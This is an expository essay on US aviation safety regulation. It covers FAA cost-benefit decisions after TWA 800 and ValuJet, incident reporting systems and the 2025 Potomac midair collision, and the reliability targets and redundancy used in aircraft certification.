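The FAA applied the same kind of test to the cargo-hold smoke detectors that might have helped ValuJet Flight 592. A House committee found that the agency had rejected the NTSB's request for them because it thought the safety gain would not justify the cost. FAA officials may have been complacent when they answered Schiavo's warnings by saying there had never been a major crash, but the duty to weigh costs against benefits also makes a rule harder to justify when no crash has happened.

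### Fuel tanks after TWA 800

On 17 July 1996, less than ten weeks after the ValuJet crash, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the nearly empty centre wing tank. It could not be certain what had ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit outside the tank had probably sent excess voltage into it through the fuel-gauge wiring.

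Designers had always tried to prevent such explosions by keeping sparks out of the tank. In December 1996, long before it had settled on a cause, the NTSB asked the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive vapour in their tanks. One method it suggested was inerting, which means feeding nitrogen into the space above the fuel until there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that air forces had protected combat aircraft this way for decades.

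Early estimates put the cost of inerting far above its benefits. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998), from an expert group of manufacturers, airlines, pilots and regulators, estimated that on-board systems would cost at least $20 billion over ten years. The FAA estimated that explosions would cost $2 billion over the same period if nothing changed. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that one committee member, Paul Hudson of a consumer group, opposed the report and called its cost figures "inaccurate".

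By August 2000 the FAA had come to accept that airlines should eventually use nitrogen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Checks of Wiring on Jets Are Urged*. The following year, a second advisory group concluded in a draft report that the costs would "far exceed the benefits", though it urged more research. Carol Carmody, acting chairman of the NTSB, told Flight International that the group's conclusion disappointed her, and that the recent explosion of a Thai Airways 737 on the ground in Bangkok showed the danger was continuing. An air-safety campaign group filed a formal dissent in March 2002, according to NADA/F's *Fuel Tank Inerting*. In July 2005, Claims Journal quoted Mark Rosenker of the NTSB saying that fuel tanks were "as flammable today as they were in 1996".

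In the meantime the FAA had concentrated on sparks. In 2001 it ordered manufacturers to search their designs for anything that could ignite the vapour. The FAA's final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), lists several ignition sources that the searches missed and that came to light later. On some Airbus A320s a loose screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump. One Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. The FAA concluded that it would probably never find every ignition source and had to deal with the vapour too.

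The agency had also developed a prototype inerting system that worked on airliners, and the expected cost had fallen enormously. The agency proposed a rule in November 2005 and adopted it in July 2008, but the rule failed the cost-benefit test both times on the agency's own central estimates.

| | 2005 proposal | 2008 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions with no action | 1 per 60 million flight hours | 1 per 100 million flight hours |
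| Share of explosions in flight | 100% | 80% |
| Value of a statistical life | $3 million | $5.5 million |
| Benefits, discounted | $495 million | $657 million |
| Costs, discounted | $808 million | $1,012 million |
| Shortfall | $313 million | $355 million |

In its 2008 estimate of the benefits, the FAA expected 3.64 explosions on passenger airliners by 2042 if nobody did anything. It assumed that the search for sparks would prevent half of them and that inerting would prevent another 1.52. An average explosion would kill about 116 people, so the lives saved by inerting were worth roughly 1.52 × 116 × $5.5 million, or $970 million. Destroyed aircraft and lost ticket sales raised the total to about $1.5 billion, and discounting cut it to $657 million.

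The FAA's average of 116 deaths per explosion depended on the share of explosions it expected in flight, because it assumed 142 deaths in the air and 14 on the ground. Of the three accidental explosions in its recent record, only TWA 800 had happened in the air, so Airbus and several airlines wanted the agency to assume that a third of future explosions would happen in flight. Boeing estimated 80 per cent, based on how long the tanks held flammable vapour in the air and on the ground. The FAA accepted Boeing's figure because three accidents were too few to project from. Assuming a third would have lowered the average to about 57 deaths and halved the value of the lives saved.

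The FAA justified going ahead by arguing that an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. It put the chance that the benefits would exceed the costs at about one in four, and said the rule would pay for itself if it prevented a single large in-flight explosion by 2012. That second argument is weak, because almost any safety rule pays for itself if one assumes that the disaster is about to happen. A better reason is that the search for sparks might prevent fewer explosions than the assumed half. If it prevented only a quarter, the new rule's shortfall would shrink from $355 million to $23 million, and the sparks that manufacturers had missed suggested that half was optimistic.

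The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, told White House officials in its *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008) that it could not support the proposal as written. The final rule gave airlines nine years to fit the equipment to existing aircraft, which set the deadline in 2017, 21 years after the crash. The delay allowed engineers to develop a much cheaper system. But it also shows how unreliable cost estimates can be in these tests, since an estimate of $20 billion had helped to keep inerting off the agenda. The 1998 and 2008 estimates cover different fleets and periods, so they can't be compared exactly, but the FAA itself called the new technology "vastly cheaper than originally thought".

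### Cargo pilots and the number of people on board

The fuel-tank rule applied to new freighters but not existing ones. The FAA assumed that an in-flight explosion on a freighter would kill only two people, and calculated that fitting inerting systems to existing freighters would cost about $31 billion for each life saved. The figure is so high partly because the agency discounted future benefits. It placed the expected accident about 50 years ahead, when a life counts for roughly a thirtieth of its present value.

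Small crews also weakened the case for giving cargo pilots more rest. In 2011 the FAA revised its limits on pilots' working hours because tired pilots were making sometimes fatal mistakes. It dropped the requirements for cargo airlines. Its officials said the requirements would have cost those airlines up to $300 million over ten years. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, urged cargo airlines to follow the rules voluntarily, but Claims Journal reported in 2012 that none had agreed.

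At the $6.2 million per life then in use, $300 million is equivalent to 48 lives. With two people on each freighter, the rule would have had to prevent 24 fatal crashes in ten years for the lives saved alone to justify its cost. Counting the aircraft as well lowers that to about four, because the fuel-tank analysis valued the loss of a freighter and its crew at $77 million. For passenger airliners, where an in-flight explosion was valued at $841 million, preventing one would have been more than enough.

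A tired pilot is as likely to crash carrying parcels as carrying passengers, so the exemption reflects how few people would die in a cargo crash. This is defensible if the aim is to save as many lives as possible for the money. But freighters share runways and airspace with airliners and fly over the same cities, and a calculation that counts only the crew leaves out the other people a crash could kill. The cost-benefit formula also gives the pilots little protection, because it sets no limit on the risk to any one person. The FAA's guidelines for faults in aircraft already in service do include such a limit, however few people share the risk.

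### Putting the nickname to the test

Critics had called the FAA a tombstone agency for years before anyone tried to measure whether the label was accurate. In *The FAA*, Rebecca Lutte and Brent Bowen compared the agency's activity in the 12 months before and the 12 months after each of six accidents. These were all the accidents between 1988 and 1999 in which a scheduled US airline lost an aircraft and at least 100 people died.

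They counted 16 kinds of activity, including new rules, proposed rules, inspections, fines and warning letters. To decide how much each should count, they asked airline safety staff, pilots, FAA inspectors, NTSB investigators and academics how far they agreed that it improved safety, on a seven-point scale. Almost half of those they approached gave usable answers. Lutte and Bowen multiplied each count by its average rating, added the results and divided by the sum of the ratings:

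*Activity score* = (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*A*₁₆) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₁₆)

Here *A* is the number of times the FAA carried out an activity and *w* is the experts' rating of it.

| Accident | Place | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | Scotland | 124.3 | 110.0 | −11.5% |
| United 232, 1989 | Iowa | 477.3 | 618.8 | +29.6% |
| USAir 427, 1994 | Pennsylvania | 370.1 | 388.6 | +4.9% |
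| American 965, 1995 | Colombia | 426.7 | 384.3 | −9.9% |
| ValuJet 592, 1996 | Florida | 47.3 | 173.9 | +267.6% |
| TWA 800, 1996 | New York | 240.9 | 349.9 | +45.2% |

Activity rose after all four accidents in the United States and fell after the two abroad. Lutte and Bowen concluded that this pattern supports the nickname, and suggested that media coverage might explain the huge rise after the ValuJet accident.

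Six accidents is a very small sample, and the two abroad differed from the others in more than location. A bomb destroyed the Pan Am aircraft, so more maintenance inspections would not have been an obvious response. Lutte and Bowen also did not compare these airlines with ones that had no crashes. The years after ValuJet and TWA 800 overlap by about ten months, so a general increase in inspections could have raised both scores, although the fall at American during 1996 is evidence against this.

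The score is also a weak measure of rulemaking, because inspections so outnumber rules that they dominate it. After the United crash, ramp inspections of maintenance rose by 1,522, while the number of new rules never changed by more than six after any of the accidents. The study classed new rules as not improving safety because their average rating fell below a cut-off of five out of seven. Yet 33 of the 58 experts who rated them agreed at least slightly that they did improve safety.

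A rise in FAA activity after a crash doesn't show that the agency had neglected the hazard before it, because a diligent regulator would also inspect an airline more closely after it lost an aircraft. A fairer test would be to count how often the FAA waited for deaths before fixing a hazard it already knew about, as it did with the Dulles crash.

### The critics and the defence

Schiavo and several NTSB members thought the FAA waited far too often. The pilot training rules are a good example. The FAA began revising them in 1999 and published a proposal shortly before a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. In 2012 it expected airlines to comply by 2019. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, told Claims Journal that many useful measures were under discussion, "but they cost money and it's going very slowly".

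A good safety record can make a new rule harder to justify. When Goglia spoke, American airlines had gone 43 months without a fatal crash. Bill Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, thought this record might be the main reason the FAA could not act before accidents, because each year without deaths left the agency with fewer deaths to count in favour of a new rule.

Congress can order the FAA to make a rule without a cost-benefit test, but its attention tends to follow crashes too. This is partly because legislators have less reason to take up a hazard that nobody is writing about, and Nader complained that reporters took an interest in the FAA's oversight only after people had died.

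The FAA's defenders reply that money spent on a very small risk could save more lives elsewhere. If other safety programmes could save a life for $5.5 million, the $31 billion per life saved that the FAA calculated for existing freighters would save more than 5,000 people. The argument is partly right, but when the FAA drops a rule, nobody moves the airline's savings into safer roads. Some of the money goes to passengers as lower fares and some to shareholders.

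They also point out that people can imagine endless hazards. Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, told The Air Current that if the agency took the public's view of safety to its logical extreme, "there would be no aviation industry". A regulator does need some way to decide which hazards deserve attention, but it can ask for evidence without waiting for deaths. There was evidence of both hazards before the ValuJet and Paris crashes, because there had already been a cargo fire and a DC-10 had already lost a door.

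Rules made in alarm can also do little good. A National Academies review describes how political pressure after an in-flight explosion led the FAA to impose strict new security measures, because people wrongly assumed that a bomb had caused it. The measures raised costs and inconvenienced passengers with no measurable gain in safety. The review does not name the accident, but the description fits TWA 800. If so, the response to the actual cause was much slower.

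After the Colgan crash, Congress required airline first officers to hold a licence that generally takes 1,500 hours of flying. This was not among the 25 new recommendations the NTSB had made. The FAA found that the extra hours would not meaningfully improve safety, but it had to carry out the law, and many airlines blame the requirement for a shortage of regional pilots. These cases are good reasons to avoid legislating in a hurry after a disaster and to deal with known hazards earlier, when there is time to work out which remedy is best.

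### Child seats

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap. After a child travelling without a seat died in the 1989 United crash at Sioux City, Iowa, the NTSB asked the FAA to require proper restraints for children this young. The FAA refused, arguing that some parents who had to buy another ticket would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

Whether this is right depends mainly on how many families would switch to driving. Suppose, for illustration, that small children take 5 million flights a year and that child seats would save one life every two years. Suppose also that each family has three members, and that driving instead of flying adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of them. If 2 per cent of the families switched, driving would cause 0.3 extra deaths a year, fewer than the 0.5 the seats would prevent. If 5 per cent switched, it would cause 0.75,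 more than the seats would prevent. The break-even point is about 3.3 per cent.

The FAA was right to count deaths on the road, because a child's death in a car matters as much as one in an aircraft. The refusal also shows that a rule can fail the test even after a death. But the agency treated a forecast of how families would respond to an untried rule as a reason not to act, while in the flight-recorder case it treated the lack of a reliable forecast the same way. For child seats, at least, better evidence is obtainable. Airlines know how family bookings change when fares rise, and a trial of cheap seats for small children would show how much of the extra cost, and therefore of the extra driving, the FAA could avoid.

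## Learning from close calls: incident reporting and the 2025 Washington collision

Cost-benefit tests favour action on hazards that have already killed people, but many of those hazards cause close calls first. A close call is an event that could easily have ended in an accident but didn't, often because of luck. Since the 1970s American aviation has built several systems for recording close calls, so that the accident-learning loop can start without a crash. These systems are the main alternative to tombstone safety. Yet they had recorded a danger near Reagan National Airport in Washington for years before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people.

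### TWA 514 and confidential reporting

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles airport. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were about 44 miles away. The pilots took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The controller assumed the pilots would keep themselves clear of high ground, and the rules did not make clear who was right.

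About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had recently begun inviting its crews to report their own mistakes, and it used this crew's report to warn its other pilots. TWA's pilots did not get the warning because the airlines had no regular way to share such warnings with each other.

The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send in reports. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards and alert whoever can deal with them, then remove the names and add the report to a public database.

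The FAA is not allowed to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of an unintentional mistake in some other way, it usually waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

This protection is necessary because the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it. In a review of a book on the subject for LSE Business Review, Downer gave the example of a controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs. The controller might barely avoid a disaster and leave no trace of it, or never notice the danger.

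Airlines and the FAA later set up similar programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline's employees report to a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff, who decide what to correct. The controllers' version is the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). Both reject reports that involve gross negligence, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

### Flight data and safety management

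Voluntary reports can explain how something went wrong, but they don't reliably show how often it happens, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them. Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) addresses this with data that the aircraft records on every flight. An airline sets limits for measures such as speed and rate of descent, and software flags each flight that exceeds one. If flights repeatedly exceed the same limit on approach to one airport, the approach itself may be at fault.

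Each airline sees only a small part of the traffic, so the FAA pools the results in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, in 2024, according to the NTSB's final report on the Washington accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Programme | What goes in | What comes out |
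|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Voluntary reports from anyone in aviation | Alerts and a public database without names |
| ASAP and ATSAP | Voluntary reports from airline staff and controllers | Corrections agreed by managers, unions and the FAA |
| FOQA | Data recorded on routine flights | Counts of flights that exceeded set limits |
| ASIAS | Pooled reports, flight data and radar data | Trends and comparisons, mostly for members |
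| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Accident studies and, later, pooled data | Safety measures that members agree to adopt |
| Safety management system | An organisation's own reports and data | Ranked hazards, remedies and checks on the remedies |

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. It grew out of a White House commission's 1997 goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. The team worked out what had caused past accidents, scored possible remedies by how much risk each would remove and how practical it was, and asked its members to adopt the best ones voluntarily. By its own estimate, the risk of dying on an American airliner fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

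A safety management system is meant to make this kind of work routine inside each organisation. Managers have to look for hazards, judge how likely and serious each one is, choose a remedy and check whether it works. In 2010, after the Colgan crash, Congress ordered the FAA to require airlines to have these systems, and they had to be in place by 2018. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which employs the controllers, has one too.

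### Do airlines learn from events that kill nobody?

Carl Macrae spent time with flight safety investigators at five large airlines and two safety agencies in Britain and Australia, and described their work in *Close Calls* (2014). Macrae describes close calls as a "less pure seam" than disasters. Everyone agrees after a crash that something went badly wrong, but investigators of close calls first have to decide which of many small oddities mattered.

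Some close calls are obvious. In 1989 a Boeing 747 trying to land at Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel by a few feet, and guests ran out into the street. But most look like ordinary flying, in which people constantly make small errors and correct them. Macrae's fieldwork is good evidence of how skilled investigators recognise a warning, though it was not designed to measure whether this reduced accidents.

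In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had a wide mix of causes went on to have fewer accidents. They suggest that a varied record makes it harder to blame the pilot each time and stop investigating. Mainly specialist airlines benefited, while those with a broader business seemed to learn more from other companies' experience and from better technology.

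Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied near misses separately from accidents in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline with its own record in other years, so that lasting differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was plain, but not after those without a clear sign of danger.

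Neither study is an experiment, and both depend on which events airlines reported. A careful airline may report more incidents and also have fewer accidents, without the reporting causing the drop in accidents. Still, the 2016 result fits what Macrae found about recognition, and it suggests that reporting has a limit. People can take an event that ended well as proof that the safeguards work, and those who do have no reason to change anything.

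### The collision over the Potomac

Reagan National is on the west bank of the Potomac. A helicopter route, Route 4, ran down the east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet, under the path airliners take to runway 33, a secondary runway. A helicopter flying at 200 feet directly over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent to runway 33, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted out over the water. Army standards allowed pilots to stray from their altitude by up to 100 feet.

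The FAA relied on controllers, and much of the time on pilots, to keep helicopters and airliners apart. It did not intend the route to do this. Pilots used visual separation, in which a pilot tells the controller that he can see the other aircraft and then takes responsibility for avoiding it. This is a version of the method that had failed over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

On the night of the accident, American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. A Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying down the river, training with night vision goggles. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He asked the jet to switch to runway 33 and told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was still six and a half nautical miles away and was one of several sets of lights in the dark. The helicopter's instructor said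 he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed.

The instructor had probably not identified the right aircraft. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone on the Black Hawk pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, well above the route's ceiling. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

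### What the records contained

After the accident, investigators searched each of the systems for close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The NTSB published these counts:

| Source | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports (ASAP) | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (ATSAP) | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
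| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| NASA's public database (ASRS) | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Cockpit orders to climb or descend (FOQA) | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
| Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some events more than once. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal and uneventful, since a nautical mile is a long way to a pilot who can see the other aircraft. The 85 in the last row, about two a month, are much more worrying.

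If encounters that close had happened at the same rate since the FAA first published the helicopter routes in 1986, about 1,000 would have occurred before one ended in a collision. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the rate in earlier years. But it shows how almost everyone who used the arrangement could think it worked even though it was far too dangerous for an airline airport.

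One Army pilot estimated that he had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. Controllers told him to hold each time, and he said it had never occurred to him that the two paths might conflict.

### The proposals to move the route

Some people did recognise the danger. In May 2013 a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) describes how the jet came within 200 feet of the helicopter and had to abandon its landing. Like the DC-10 door failure at Windsor, this was a precursor that killed no one but showed what could go wrong.

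Controllers at the airport responded by forming a working group on helicopters. They proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295 and away from the approach to runway 33. Members told investigators they got no formal answer. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The group raised the idea again in later years. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or a reply, so this history is based on participants' recollections.

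The group then proposed a more modest change in 2022, marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more alert. One of them was where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office rejected the proposal because its specification reserved hotspots for places on the ground.

In May 2023, staff at the radar centre that handles the region's arrivals proposed reducing the number of landings per hour, but the rate stayed the same. The Associated Press' *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reported that the FAA denied the request, while the Eno Center for Transportation cites testimony that the request never reached the right managers.

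The FAA's rules also required an annual review of each helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any such review for Washington.

### Why the data did not lead to action

The most widely used measure of collision risk worked badly where the two paths crossed. Airliners carry a device that first alerts pilots to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders them to climb or descend. It doesn't give these orders below 900 feet during descent, because too many would be false. Flight 5342 received only a traffic alert, about 20 seconds before the collision. Airlines had to report the orders but not the alerts, and about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record the alerts for later analysis.

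Reagan National therefore looked fairly safe. It had 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of the 257 airports the FAA tracked. An analyst using this rate to choose which airports to examine would have had little reason to pick Reagan National.

Radar data covered the last few hundred feet, but the reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. An automated FAA tool sent them 874 risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. They classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls throughout that period. If both crews had accepted visual separation, nobody had broken a rule, however close the aircraft came. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close" that applied regardless of visual separation.

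Helicopter crews seldom learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When one helicopter operator found out after the accident, it changed its procedures. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not analyse flight data from its helicopters. Pentagon policy required a programme to do that analysis, but an Army official testified that requests to fund it had been refused. An analysis after the accident found that 49 per cent of flights on the northern part of Route 4 had gone above the ceiling at some point, which the Army had not known.

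Confidentiality was also part of the problem. ASIAS members own the data that airlines submit and decide what outsiders may see, and even the NTSB received only summaries of the voluntary reports. This restriction encourages people to keep reporting, but it also prevented those best placed to combine the airlines' data with the Army's from doing so. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter and publish a database of such encounters based on aircraft positions. This would avoid the conflict between confidentiality and sharing data, because radar tracks don't depend on people's willingness to report their mistakes.

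In the FAA's defence, its analysts didn't know where to look, as investigators later did. Controllers had filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace in 11 years, and about one in 1,900 concerned a close call with a helicopter. An analyst at headquarters could easily have missed those few reports.

The offices that received the controllers' proposals do not have that excuse. The working group had already done the analysis and drawn a circle on the map. But unlike the NTSB, it had no right to a reply, so managers could let its proposal lapse without recording a decision or giving a reason.

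Moving the route or landing fewer aircraft would also have inconvenienced somebody immediately, whereas leaving things alone did no harm until the night of the accident. Controllers described a habit of "making it work" when traffic was heavy, which included sending some arrivals to runway 33. Some staff feared retaliation for raising concerns, and one safety specialist would talk to investigators only after she had retired. But controllers also said they felt comfortable filing confidential reports, and they had filed 520. Reporting itself seems to have worked reasonably well at the tower, and the failure came after the reports were filed.

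### Hazards that close calls did remove

The helicopter routes came from a close call. Controllers at the same airport once cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter for take-off at about the same time, on paths that crossed. The 727's captain stopped on the grass beyond the runway, about 130 feet from the river, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in February 1986. The FAA acted without waiting for deaths, but the routes it drew up put helicopters beneath the approach to runway 33.

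United's 1974 warning to its pilots was also a success, though a small one, and so was the helicopter operator's change to its procedures. Cases like these are hard to count, but the overall record is easier to measure. Between the Colgan crash in 2009 and the collision in 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Airlines had very few disasters of their own to learn from in those years, and the accident rate stayed extremely low.

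Learning from close calls does not explain all of this. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team drew its first remedies mainly from fatal accidents, and one of the most important, better terrain warnings, built on warning systems that had become compulsory because of the TWA 514 crash. Engines and navigation also improved. The record is good evidence that reporting and flight data are part of a system that works well, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute on their own.

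### What the FAA and Congress have done since

The FAA closed the airspace to most helicopters immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, to keep helicopters off that part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use and to give them an alternative route. Three days later the FAA removed the segment from its charts, which the board judged to be more than it had requested. The FAA made this change 44 days after the accident, although controllers had first asked for something similar nearly 12 years before the accident.

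The board adopted its findings on 27 January 2026. It attributed the collision to the position of the route, the FAA's failure to review it or act on warnings, and too much reliance on visual separation. Other causes it named were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army.

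By then the FAA had also cut arrivals at the airport from 36 an hour to 30, and that month it issued a rule restricting the use of runway 33 while helicopters are nearby. It also announced a single agency-wide safety management system, with a new office to run it. The board had not recommended the office, and the Eno Center for Transportation wondered whether it would change anything beyond the agency's structure. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators in February that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026).

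In July 2026, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" behind the accident (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). That is a fair description of progress on the national recommendations, though the FAA had dealt with the particular crossing where 67 people died. An agency can redraw one chart in weeks, but it takes years to equip thousands of aircraft or persuade staff that it is safe to speak up.

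Congress has mostly argued about equipment. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position, using a system called ADS-B Out. Its companion, ADS-B In, shows pilots the aircraft around them but is optional. In a simulation of the accident, a system of this kind alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Homendy says the NTSB has recommended ADS-B In 17 times since 2006. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start work on requiring it in some airspace, then repealed the instruction in 2018. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue any further requirement.

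Homendy said fitting it cost around $50,000 per American Airlines aircraft. The government currently values a life at $14.2 million, so the 67 lives lost in the collision are worth about $950 million, enough to equip 19,000 airliners at that price, though in 2024 those deaths had not yet happened.

In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill to require ADS-B In. It failed by one vote in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing costs and security risks. In April, the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, 396 to 10 (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, 2026). It gave the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention technology and exempted fighters, bombers and drones. The NTSB said the amended bill would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. The victims'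 families objected that it relied on technology that was not ready to install, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would be pressed to allow delays. Don Beyer, whose district includes the airport, voted for the bill but regretted its exceptions for some private aircraft (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer Delivers Floor Remarks on ALERT Act*, 2026).

On 17 November 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a compromise that would require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported that Cruz expected Congress to pass the compromise before the end of the year. The negotiators had not yet agreed on what to require of military aircraft.

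## Why aviation can learn from crashes and some other technologies cannot

Crash investigations and incident reports help correct aircraft that are already flying. But before a new design can carry passengers, a regulator has to decide whether it is safe enough, and no test could run long enough to settle the question. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that aviation works around this limit by changing its designs slowly and correcting them after failures. Industries that have only a few machines, or machines that differ widely, can't easily copy this method.

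### The billion-hour target

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024) describes how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe. It defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With rare exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

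The target applies to one kind of failure, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, rather than to the whole aircraft. British officials derived it for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that a design had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

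1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption that let officials avoid adding up every hazard. The FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat it as a target accident rate.

A unit that just met a target of one failure per billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. A thousand units running day and night would still need 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

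Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used records from six programs in which each bug the testers removed left rarer ones behind. They assumed this pattern would continue and set a reliability target ten times stricter than the FAA's. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

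Airlines accumulate operating hours much faster than laboratories do. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they reach ten million hours in eight months. The British allowance was one catastrophic system failure of any kind in that many hours. The same fleet would take 67 years to reach a billion hours. Airline service can therefore soon show whether a common airliner is about as safe as its makers predicted, but checking the target for any one failure can take decades.

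### Redundancy and independence

Engineers use redundancy, meaning spare parts or systems that can take over when one fails, to achieve on paper a failure rate too low to confirm by testing. Suppose an aircraft has three control channels and can fly on any one of them. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Testers can measure each channel's failure rate within months.

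Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if one failure does not make the others more likely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes cases in which this condition did not hold. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended below the ash, and the crew landed at Jakarta. In the 1989 United accident in Iowa, the DC-10's tail engine exploded and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems.

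Identical backups can share a mistake. In 1996 the two guidance computers on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket ran the same software, which produced a number too large for them to handle. They shut down within milliseconds of each other, and the rocket broke up. Maintenance staff can also repeat a mistake on parts that are physically separate. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff left the seals out of the oil lines on all three engines.

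Extra parts can even make an aircraft less safe. Downer gives an invented example of an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. One engine in ten fails during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8 per cent. With four, the engines almost never all fail, but an explosion is more likely, so the chance rises to 3.9 per cent. Boeing used realistic figures to make a similar argument for the twin-engined 777.

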